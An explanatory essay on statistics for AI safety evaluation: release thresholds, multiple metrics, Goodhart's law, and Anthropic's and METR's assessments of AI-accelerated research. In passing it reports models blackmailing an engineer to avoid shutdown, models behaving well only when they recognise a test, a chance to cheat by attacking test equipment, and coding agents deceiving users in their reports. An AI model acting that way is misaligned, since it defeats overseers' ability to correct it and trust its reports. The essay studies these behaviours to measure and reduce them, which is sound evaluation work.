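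Ordinary sampling takes too many trials when failures are very rare. Showing that a model is right 99.999% of the time would take about 300,000 trials without an error. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its trials where failures are likely. Suppose that failures happen only in one recognisable type of task, which makes up 1% of real use. Then 3,000 trials of that type without an error would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1% for that type and 0.001% overall, the same overall bound as 300,000 ordinary trials. If failures also happen elsewhere, the overall bound is wrong. The paper tested its method on school mathematics problems, where mistakes follow patterns, but dishonesty or sabotage may be less predictable.

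### The questions in the benchmark and the questions outside it

In all these calculations, n is the number of independent trials, which can be far smaller than the number of answers. The study of repeated inference collected 9,000 answers from each model, but used only 90 prompts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters by distinguishing benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included.

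Suppose that a benchmark has J questions and the model answers each one K times. Let B be the variance between questions, because some are harder for the model than others, and let W be the variance between repeated answers to the same question. The variance of the average score is then

- W/(JK) for benchmark accuracy
- B/J + W/(JK) for generalised accuracy

If a model answers each of 100 questions ten times and scores 80%, with B = 0.10 and W = 0.06, the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 6.4 for generalised accuracy. Raising the number of answers per question from ten to 100 cuts the first margin to 0.5 points but the second only to 6.2. The evaluator has to write more questions to reduce the second much further.

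Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this happened with some of the 22 models that Keller and colleagues tested. They recommend a statistical model that estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. This approach gives narrower margins of error for generalised accuracy but needs more assumptions.

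Someone deciding whether to release a model usually needs generalised accuracy, since users won't type the benchmark's exact questions. But generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, so it doesn't correct for the differences between test prompts and real use that OpenAI found with WildChat.

### Choosing the threshold

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a procedure from financial risk management. The developer first identifies what could go wrong in a particular application and how much risk the people responsible will accept, then translates this into acceptable rates of false alarms and misses. Next, the developer collects examples that people have labelled as good or bad, picks a threshold using some of them, and checks it on the rest. The procedure is meant for judging single answers, such as whether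 a chatbot has made something up, but release decisions involve the same two errors, since a developer can hold back a safe model (a false alarm) or release an unsafe one (a miss).

The relative cost of these errors determines how much doubt is tolerable. If a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M and the probability that the model is unsafe is p, the developer should hold the model back when pM > (1 − p)F, or

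p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/21 chance of being unsafe, so the developer should hold back even a model that is 94% likely to be safe. Nobody can reliably estimate this ratio for a catastrophe, but the formula can also be used to infer the ratio implied by a developer's decision. A developer that releases a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe is treating a miss as less than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and others can ask whether it believes that.

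Engineers also add safety margins, and the review of 210 benchmarks recommends them for AI. A margin should be based on the size of the error it is meant to cover. If forecasts from test conversations can be too low by a factor of 11, a developer that wants a real failure rate below 1 in 1,000 should aim for 1 in 11,000 in testing, which takes about 33,000 trials without a failure. Improving the forecast may take less work than running that many trials.

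Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose minimum thresholds for every developer. Under one of them, a developer would need stronger safeguards when a model's success rate on a simulated network attack is distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky trial doesn't decide the outcome. But a single success always raises the lower end above zero, so this requirement has no effect. The number of trials matters much more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the safeguards in ten trials and a 92% chance in fifty, so a developer could avoid them by testing less. Anterola and colleagues guard against this by fixing the number of trials, the computing budget and the test software in advance. They would also publish the interval, which is 3% to 56% for two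 successes in ten trials.

*READY or Not* (2026) applies the same approach to AI agents that handle some cases themselves and pass the rest to human reviewers. It used one group of cases to set the cut-off between the two, aiming for five percentage points above the required success rate, and then froze the cut-off. It tested the result on 375 new cases and reported the lower end of a 95% interval. The interval covers only the cases the agent handled, because the paper assumed the humans' success rate.

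### False precision

One objection to risk estimates is that they make guesses look like measurements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that risk assessment works in the nuclear industry because engineers can specify and bound the ways a plant might fail. They can't do this for general-purpose AI. Most current models of AI risk also treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification, even though a model with ten inputs has 45 pairwise correlations that could matter.

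These correlations can greatly increase the error in an estimate. Suppose an estimate is the product of five numbers, each of which could be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12. If they all go in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 243.

Jackson and colleagues still want more quantitative modelling. They argue that without it, nobody can compare risks across domains or tell whether a safeguard is strong enough, and that building a model itself shows which assumptions and evidence it depends on. The reviewers of the 210 benchmarks add that risk estimates are approximate in nuclear power and aviation too. Engineers in those fields use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk, and then add safety factors.

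Whether the imprecision matters depends on the decision. An estimate can support a decision if it stays on the same side of the decision threshold for every plausible input. Otherwise, it mainly helps identify which input to investigate next. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm from cybercrime, far above their reference level of $1 billion. Their figure is proportional to an estimate of global cybercrime losses that could be five times too high, but correcting for that would still leave nearly $14 billion. Errors in the other inputs, many of which are their own guesses, could more easily change the conclusion, and they leave out the help that AI gives defenders. They gave no estimate for biological weapons because they judged the evidence too thin.

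### An illustrative example: a decision rule for an honest coding agent

In the running example, the developer writes its decision rule before either version of the coding agent attempts the tasks. It will release the new version if it can be 95% confident that the share of deceptive reports on impossible tasks hasn't risen by 5 percentage points or more. It chooses one main comparison because testing many metrics at once makes a misleading result more likely. The 5-point threshold reflects the developer's judgment about how large an increase in deceptive reports it would risk for the new version's other improvements.

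The test is too small for this rule. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so the difference in their scores depends only on tasks where one deceives the user and the other doesn't. If these make up 15% of the 100 impossible tasks and the versions are equally honest, the standard error is √(0.15/100), or 3.9 points. The upper bound is 1.645 × 3.9 = 6.4 points above the observed difference, so the new version would fail even if the two scores were identical. The developer therefore raises the number of impossible tasks to 400. An equally honest version would still fail about one time in six, while a version 5 points worse would pass one time in twenty.

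| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The upper bound is below 5 points, whether or not unresolved claims count as deceptions | Release to 5% of users and start the audit |
| The answer depends on how the evaluators count unresolved claims | Hold the release and investigate those claims |
| The upper bound is 5 points or more either way | Keep the current version |
| In the audit, the upper bound on the increase is below 3 points | Release to everyone |
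| In the audit, the upper bound is 3 points or more | Return all users to the current version |

The audit has a tighter limit because deception is rarer in real sessions. If the current version deceives users in 8% of sessions with a failed or skipped check, an increase of 5 percentage points would raise that rate by more than half.

The developer starts with 5% of users because the unchanged tasks produce only 20 natural failures. Even if the new version reported all 20 honestly, its true rate of deception after such failures could be as high as 14%. A full release would generate a million reports a month, 10% of them after a failed or skipped check, so up to 14,000 could be deceptive. In the limited release, up to 700 could be.

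If the new version fails, the developer can retrain it and test it again, but only on tasks the developer hasn't used before. The outside reviewers keep a dated copy of the rule, and a manager who wants to override the rule must give them a written reason.

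## Keeping the number of metrics under control

The decision rule for the coding agent uses one main comparison, but most evaluation suites report many metrics. The number grows because research groups publish overlapping benchmarks without coordinating, and because each goal leads to several questions and each question to several metrics.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018. Only seven had become popular standards, and 137 had stale code repositories. Benchmarks also use the same name for different metrics. One "safety score" measures whether a model avoids leaking forbidden information, while another is a weighted measure of medical safety. A single benchmark can also produce several metrics from almost the same data. NESSiE reports how often a model withholds forbidden information, how often it gives permitted information, and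 how often it does both. All three metrics depend on the same keyword matching, so a fault in it would affect them all.

Adding more safety benchmarks for AI agents hasn't produced complete coverage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) identifies 40 benchmarks that test how safely agents behave, up from two in 2023. Nine mainly cover the risks of several agents working together, but none mainly covers robustness, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request.

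A goal tree can produce just as many metrics within one organisation. Five goals with four questions each, and three metrics per question, make 60 metrics. Adding one question to every goal adds 15 more.

### A GQM plan with 242 metrics

GQM requires a reason for every metric but doesn't limit how many there are. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) used it to assess the summaries of training data that the EU AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. The paper assessed six qualities, such as clarity and completeness, in each of eight sections, which makes 48 combinations. It reports 42 goals, which would fit the seven sections taken from the EU's template without the one added for the document as a whole. However, it lists metrics for all 48 combinations, so 48 appears to be the correct count.

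These goals led to 242 metrics, about five per goal. Blankvoort and colleagues treated questions and metrics as the same thing and tied each metric to exactly one quality, which ruled out reuse. "Is this field filled in?" appears as nine metrics, one for each of nine fields.

The long list suits its purpose fairly well, because a developer can see exactly which field to fix and an assessor can check many of the items quickly. That many metrics would be much harder to justify in a test of a model's behaviour, where each might need hundreds of trials.

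Most readers will look only at the two letter grades that summarise the 242 metrics, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The rule for combining the metrics can change these grades. Bielik, a Polish model, scored 71.1% for usefulness and received a C+. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the section scores, but the plain average of Bielik's published section scores is 83.5%, and other scores in that range earned a B+. The published figure probably gives more weight to sections with more important questions, which is reasonable but lowered Bielik's result by a full grade.

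### False alarms and favourable metrics

Suppose a developer compares two equally safe versions of a model on 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the new version is worse. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

With 60 metrics it is 95%. Correlated metrics usually give a lower figure, because their false alarms tend to occur together.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version does this for the smallest p-value and then relaxes the requirement step by step for the others. Li and colleagues used it when they compared four benchmarks in pairs, which took six tests. Their smallest p-value was 0.016, which would have been significant on its own but was above the corrected threshold of 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

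The correction makes real problems harder to detect. If each of the 20 tests originally had an 80% chance of detecting a certain deterioration, dividing the 5% threshold by 20 reduces that chance to about 37%. The correction is therefore a poor choice when missing a problem is worse than a false alarm. The developer could instead repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new tasks, and act only if the second test also raises one. The probability of two false alarms in a row is 0.05² for each metric and about 5% across all 20. The chance of detecting the real deterioration would be 0.8², or 64%. If nothing is wrong, the developer would repeat only one test on average.

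A long list of metrics also makes it more likely that at least one will show an improvement by chance. If the new version is no better than the old one, but each of the 20 metrics has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A developer that chose its headline metric after seeing the results could report that improvement and leave out the other 19 results.

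The choice of metric can matter even when the data are the same. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models tested. The same program gets only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones.

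The choice of metric also affects whether R-Judge seems to measure general knowledge. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlates at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while the share of safe records that models judge correctly has a correlation of only 0.16. Someone could support either conclusion by choosing the metric after seeing the results.

Naming the main metrics in advance and publishing all the results lets readers see this kind of selection, especially if an outsider holds a dated copy of the plan. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and analysis rules before each stage of data collection. But their notes had no independent timestamps, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

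### Shortening the list

The easiest way to shorten a list is to use one metric for several questions. AT&T's inspection plan used nine metrics for 21 links between questions and metrics. At the same ratio, the tree with 60 links would need about 26. But an error in a shared metric affects every answer that relies on it, so those answers may seem to confirm each other when they agree only because of the error.

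A developer can also drop any metric for which no result would change what anyone does. A metric for a rare danger can be worth keeping even if it has been zero for two years, because a single non-zero result could stop a release. Dropping even unused metrics makes it harder to investigate unexpected problems. Keeping the transcripts helps, because evaluators can score them later, but they should treat any findings as hypotheses to test on new data.

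The number of metrics needed for a decision also depends on how close the options are. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers, using different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The models at the extremes stayed fairly stable in rank, but one in the middle ranged over nine places. One or two benchmarks may therefore be enough to identify a very unsafe model, but not to choose between two average ones.

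Another approach is to remove metrics that correlate strongly with others. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. After excluding eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated weakly, and some pairs on refusal or bias had correlations near or below zero. An evaluator who kept only one benchmark per concept would probably lose a lot of information.

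A strong correlation isn't always a good reason to remove a metric either. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted the similarity of two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Using a language model as the judge had an especially large effect. Two benchmarks may therefore correlate because their judges share a bias, and removing one benchmark would leave that bias in place.

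Scores on tests of refusal and over-refusal have a strong negative correlation, because models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Software that looked only at the size of the correlation might discard one test as redundant, but developers need both to recognise a model that breaks this pattern.

Correlations can also change with the sample of models. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between a metric from R-Judge and scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 gave correlations, positive or negative, of at least 0.5 in size, so a developer should not remove a metric because of a correlation across a handful of models.

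Keeping redundant metrics can distort an average of the scores. If three of four benchmarks measure nearly the same ability, that ability gets three quarters of the weight. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which covers 12 benchmarks outside safety, warns that averages can mislead for this reason. It also notes that a highly redundant benchmark can be worth keeping to represent its group.

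### NIST's measurement trees

Combining scores shortens the list that a decision-maker sees, though evaluators still have to collect all the data. In a pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), NIST tried a method that keeps the details visible. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications. The three tasks were discussing TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. NIST ran fixed prompts (model testing), had people try to break the applications' rules (red teaming) and had people use the applications in realistic ways (field testing). It combined the results in a measurement tree called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx).

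*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines a measurement tree as a hierarchy with data at the bottom, in which each higher point summarises the points directly below it. The designers choose the groups and the summary rules. Suppose the data are 1, 3, 2 and 2, grouped as (1, 3) and (2, 2). Taking means at each level gives 2 at the top, while taking maximums gives 3. If the groups are instead (1) and (3, 2, 2), taking means gives about 1.67. Such choices affect any composite score, but in a measurement tree the reader can see them.

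CoRIx is a tree whose lowest level holds individual answers from testers and expert annotators, converted to a scale on which 10 is the highest risk. The tree combines the answers to each question, then the questions, and then the testers' and annotators' scores for each kind of test. These steps use means, though field testing sometimes uses medians. The top score is the maximum across the three kinds of test. The table shows three results from NIST (2025), with the mean added for comparison.

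| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | CoRIx score (maximum) | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| B, TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Because the score is a maximum, Application C's better results with human testers can't offset its poor result in model testing. But Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores behind the 6.30 came from small samples. A maximum also tends to rise as evaluators add noisy scores, so applications that go through more kinds of test will tend to look riskier. If every kind of test has the same true risk and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be 0.85 points too high with three kinds of test and 1.54 points too high with ten.

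Averaging lower in the tree can hide problems from the top score. In field testing, annotators gave all three applications about 7.4 for superfluous information, but none of the overall field-testing scores is above 4.29. Readers can find this problem only by looking further down the tree.

Measurement trees can also be compared, but one ranks below another only if none of its scores is higher. If B and C had performed the same task, the rule would have left them unranked, because B would have scored lower in model testing and higher in field testing. NIST warns against comparing these applications at all because their tasks differ. Greenberg and colleagues also advise against using the trees to rank models until the trees can represent uncertainty, which NIST is working on. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

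### The case against a single safety score

A single score is most useful when the tests it combines mostly agree. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found that agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The table shows the four scores for two of the models, along with the mean and maximum calculated from them. Higher scores mean less safe behaviour.

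| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Carrying out harmful tasks | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| AgentDojo | Following instructions that an attacker has planted in data | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| InjecAgent | The same risk as AgentDojo | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| ODCV-Bench | Breaking rules to meet performance targets | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Mean | | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Maximum | | 1.00 | 0.74 |

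GPT-5.4 is safer than Grok 4.20 by the mean but less safe by the maximum. GPT-5.4 even has the worst possible score on one test of planted instructions and the best possible score on the other. But W probably overstates the disagreement between benchmarks. Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them.

Tests of more similar behaviour can agree much more closely. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so combining them is easier to justify than combining either one with a test of planted instructions.

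Metrics with low correlations can still be combined into one score. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs that need not correlate. A release decision also has to weigh all the results somehow, and a published formula at least shows the weights. The stronger objection to a single safety score is that it usually lets good results make up for bad ones. A model's points for refusing harmful requests could offset its tendency to follow an attacker's instructions.

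A developer can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each serious risk and releasing the model only if tests show with 95% confidence that it is within every limit. A model that exceeds a limit then has at most a 5% chance of release, however many other tests it passes, so this rule needs no correction for multiple testing. However, safe models have more chances to fail as the number of tests grows. Li and colleagues propose a common suite of eight to ten benchmarks. If each test wrongly failed a safe model 5% of the time, and the tests were independent, the model would fail at least one of them 34% to 40% of the time. Running more trials on each test would reduce these failures, and a developer can run more trials per test if it has fewer tests.

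## How a proxy takes the place of the goal

When a developer sets a limit for each serious risk, its staff have a reason to bring every metric within its limit. They can do this by making the model safer or by changing only the behavior that the metric detects. Goal displacement happens when a proxy replaces the goal that people chose it to serve. People reward, report and argue about the proxy, and gradually stop asking about the goal.

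Goodhart's law explains why this does damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart's law is about the relationship between a metric and a goal, while goal displacement is about what people pay attention to. The two problems can occur separately, since a company can fixate on a metric that still tracks the goal, or remember what a metric was for even after it stops tracking it.

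### Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional variant, the metric contains some error, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a large error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes this as

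M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ_G and σ_ξ, the expected value of the goal for a given score is

E[G | M] = M × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ξ²)

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best honesty score. Across the versions, the standard deviation is 3 points for true honesty and 4 for the error, which makes it 5 for the scores. The best score will on average be about 12.5 points above the mean, but that version's true honesty will be only 4.5 points above the mean (12.5 × 9/25). The developer has made real progress but, by relying on the score, will overstate it almost threefold.

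*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to overcome, because anyone who knows the two standard deviations can correct for it. Testing the winner on new tasks also removes the part of the error due to luck. But a fault in the metric, such as a judge's bias toward confident writing, will affect the new tasks too.

The correction also depends on how the errors are distributed. The 2024 paper shows that if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large improvements, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. In that case, an evaluator who sees an implausibly good score should suspect an error in the scoring script before crediting the training.

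In the extremal variant, the metric tracks the goal within the range that people have observed but not beyond it. Among today's coding agents, those that mention more problems in their reports may well leave users better informed. But if a developer trained an agent to mention as many problems as possible, its reports could bury the one important warning under 200 trivial ones. Data from ordinary agents would not reveal this, so extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

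The causal variant arises when a metric and a goal are correlated but changing one doesn't change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train another model to get higher scores. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training on those scores will then produce longer answers that are no better. A language model that judges safety could similarly rate apologetic answers as safer if safe answers happen to contain a lot of apologetic wording.

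In the adversarial variant, someone or something manipulates the metric. The 2022 paper explains that this was not expected in its experiments because the models were too weak, and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Evaluators now have to check for manipulation. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra an opportunity to cheat on a hacking exercise by attacking the test equipment. A model can also spoil a metric without touching any equipment, by behaving well only when it recognises a test. A correction worked out in advance is little help because an adversary can adapt to it too.

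### Training on the test

Anthropic has direct evidence of a metric diverging from its goal during training. In 2025 it found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which finished its pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios. Their metric was the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios that offer the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

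They first tried the obvious approach, which was to have Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test and train on the transcripts in which the AI behaved well. They later tried data in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Sonnet 4's original training | – | 22% |
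| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two models look equally safe on the test, but Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit of a much wider range of misbehaviour. In that audit, the model trained on advice did best, and training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misalignment. They call training on such scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had already trained two released models this way, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its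 training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

Data don't work just because they differ from the test. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate rose from about 1% to 19%. They also compared many datasets on the same three scenarios, so those scenarios influenced which dataset they favoured, even when no data resembled the scenarios. Because of this selection effect, which appears in the formula above, the separate audit is more convincing evidence for the advice data than the scenarios are.

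Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. In that case the tested behaviour is most of the goal, whereas the blackmail scenarios were only a sample of a much broader failure.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A test can lose its connection with the goal even if no one trains on it. Anthropic's attempts to decide whether its models could automate AI research are an example of this slower process.

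Anthropic was concerned about a catastrophe caused by AI that automates research and development in any field. It chose AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understands AI research best. In practice, it asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and it used suites of research and programming tasks to rule that out. A model that failed the tasks could hardly do the job. The suites were useful only while models failed them, because a model that passed might still be unable to do the job, which involves much more than a set of well-specified tasks.

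That period ended around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. A critic quoted by the LessWrong user wunan complained that all of Anthropic's evaluations of AI research were close to saturation, meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure further improvement. Heavy users on Anthropic's staff reported a median twofold speed-up from AI. The critic suspected that these figures were inflated, but saw very little other evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of research.

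By the February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, most of the autonomy evaluations had saturated, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

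METR (2026) published its assessment of this argument in May and judged that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the objections to the survey are quite specific:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would have ticked the same box.
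- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Employees who had misread the question in the other direction kept their original answers.
- The survey's title named the threshold, and one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers.
- One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate.

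METR also disputed the question itself, because ruling out full automation of an entry-level researcher's job doesn't rule out the danger. If AI carried out all the experiments while people chose the research directions, the job might not be fully automated, but AI progress could still speed up enormously.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this partly on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its evidence was too weak to establish it.

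### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

METR's own best-known metric was running out of room at about the same time. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives models many tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

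The estimate of h becomes unreliable when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because h then lies beyond the data. Suppose a model completes 90% of 16-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer. Its time horizon is 69 hours if b is 1.5 and 300 hours if b is 0.75. The two curves predict success rates of 96% and 94% on eight-hour tasks, and a few dozen such tasks are too few to distinguish between them.

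METR had tried to stay ahead of this problem with Time Horizon 1.1, released for 2026, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, which describes these changes, estimates that the horizon was by then growing about tenfold a year. But after METR measured Opus 4.6, staff member Joel Becker said the group was "increasingly nervous" about its published figures because the range of possible values was so wide, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. For the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which it described as near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, as quoted by the Chinese technology site 53AI.

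METR's original metric saturated because models improved faster than people could write and time long tasks. Nobody needed to game it, and it did not become a target in any obvious way. Saturation and Goodhart's law both leave evaluators with an uninformative score, but harder tasks of the same kind fix only saturation, not a metric that no longer tracks the goal.

### From automation to acceleration

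With fewer usable tests, attention moved to how much faster Anthropic was working. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, reported that each engineer now contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, and added that it doesn't reward people for lines of code. Engineers therefore have much less reason to inflate the count, but AI agents may still write longer code than people would, which would raise the count without anyone intending it.

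In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, calculated what the eightfold increase would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Under every economic model Kwa tried, the coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Anthropic staff had earlier reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that the model was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast.

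The threshold in Anthropic's policy of the same month is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the baseline as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The policy's wording answered METR's objection, since acceleration counts even if people still do part of the work.

However, making researchers faster does not speed up progress by the same factor. Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, estimates the difference. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling its pace through algorithms alone might require algorithms to improve two or three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments keeps growing as before, tripling the rate of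 improvement takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's final guess, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find, is about ten times. On these assumptions, Anthropic's employees could truthfully report a fourfold speed-up while the company was still well short of its threshold.

Anthropic's second risk report came out on 14 August. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had become less confident in it. Benzinga (2026) reports that this was because the most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. In the report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold.

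A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

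### METR's assessment of the acceleration

From August to October, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

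The estimate depends heavily on how analysts handle the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR suggested two reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that unreleased models raised it to about 1.9 from the 1.7 in an earlier system card.

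A more basic objection applies to any claim that capabilities are improving twice as fast. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each additional point means the same amount of improvement, as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Suppose an index rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next. Progress has doubled only if the later points represent as much improvement as the earlier ones. If each represents half as much, progress has not accelerated. The index can still show that something changed in October 2025, but the policy's factor of two depends on the scale as well as on the models.

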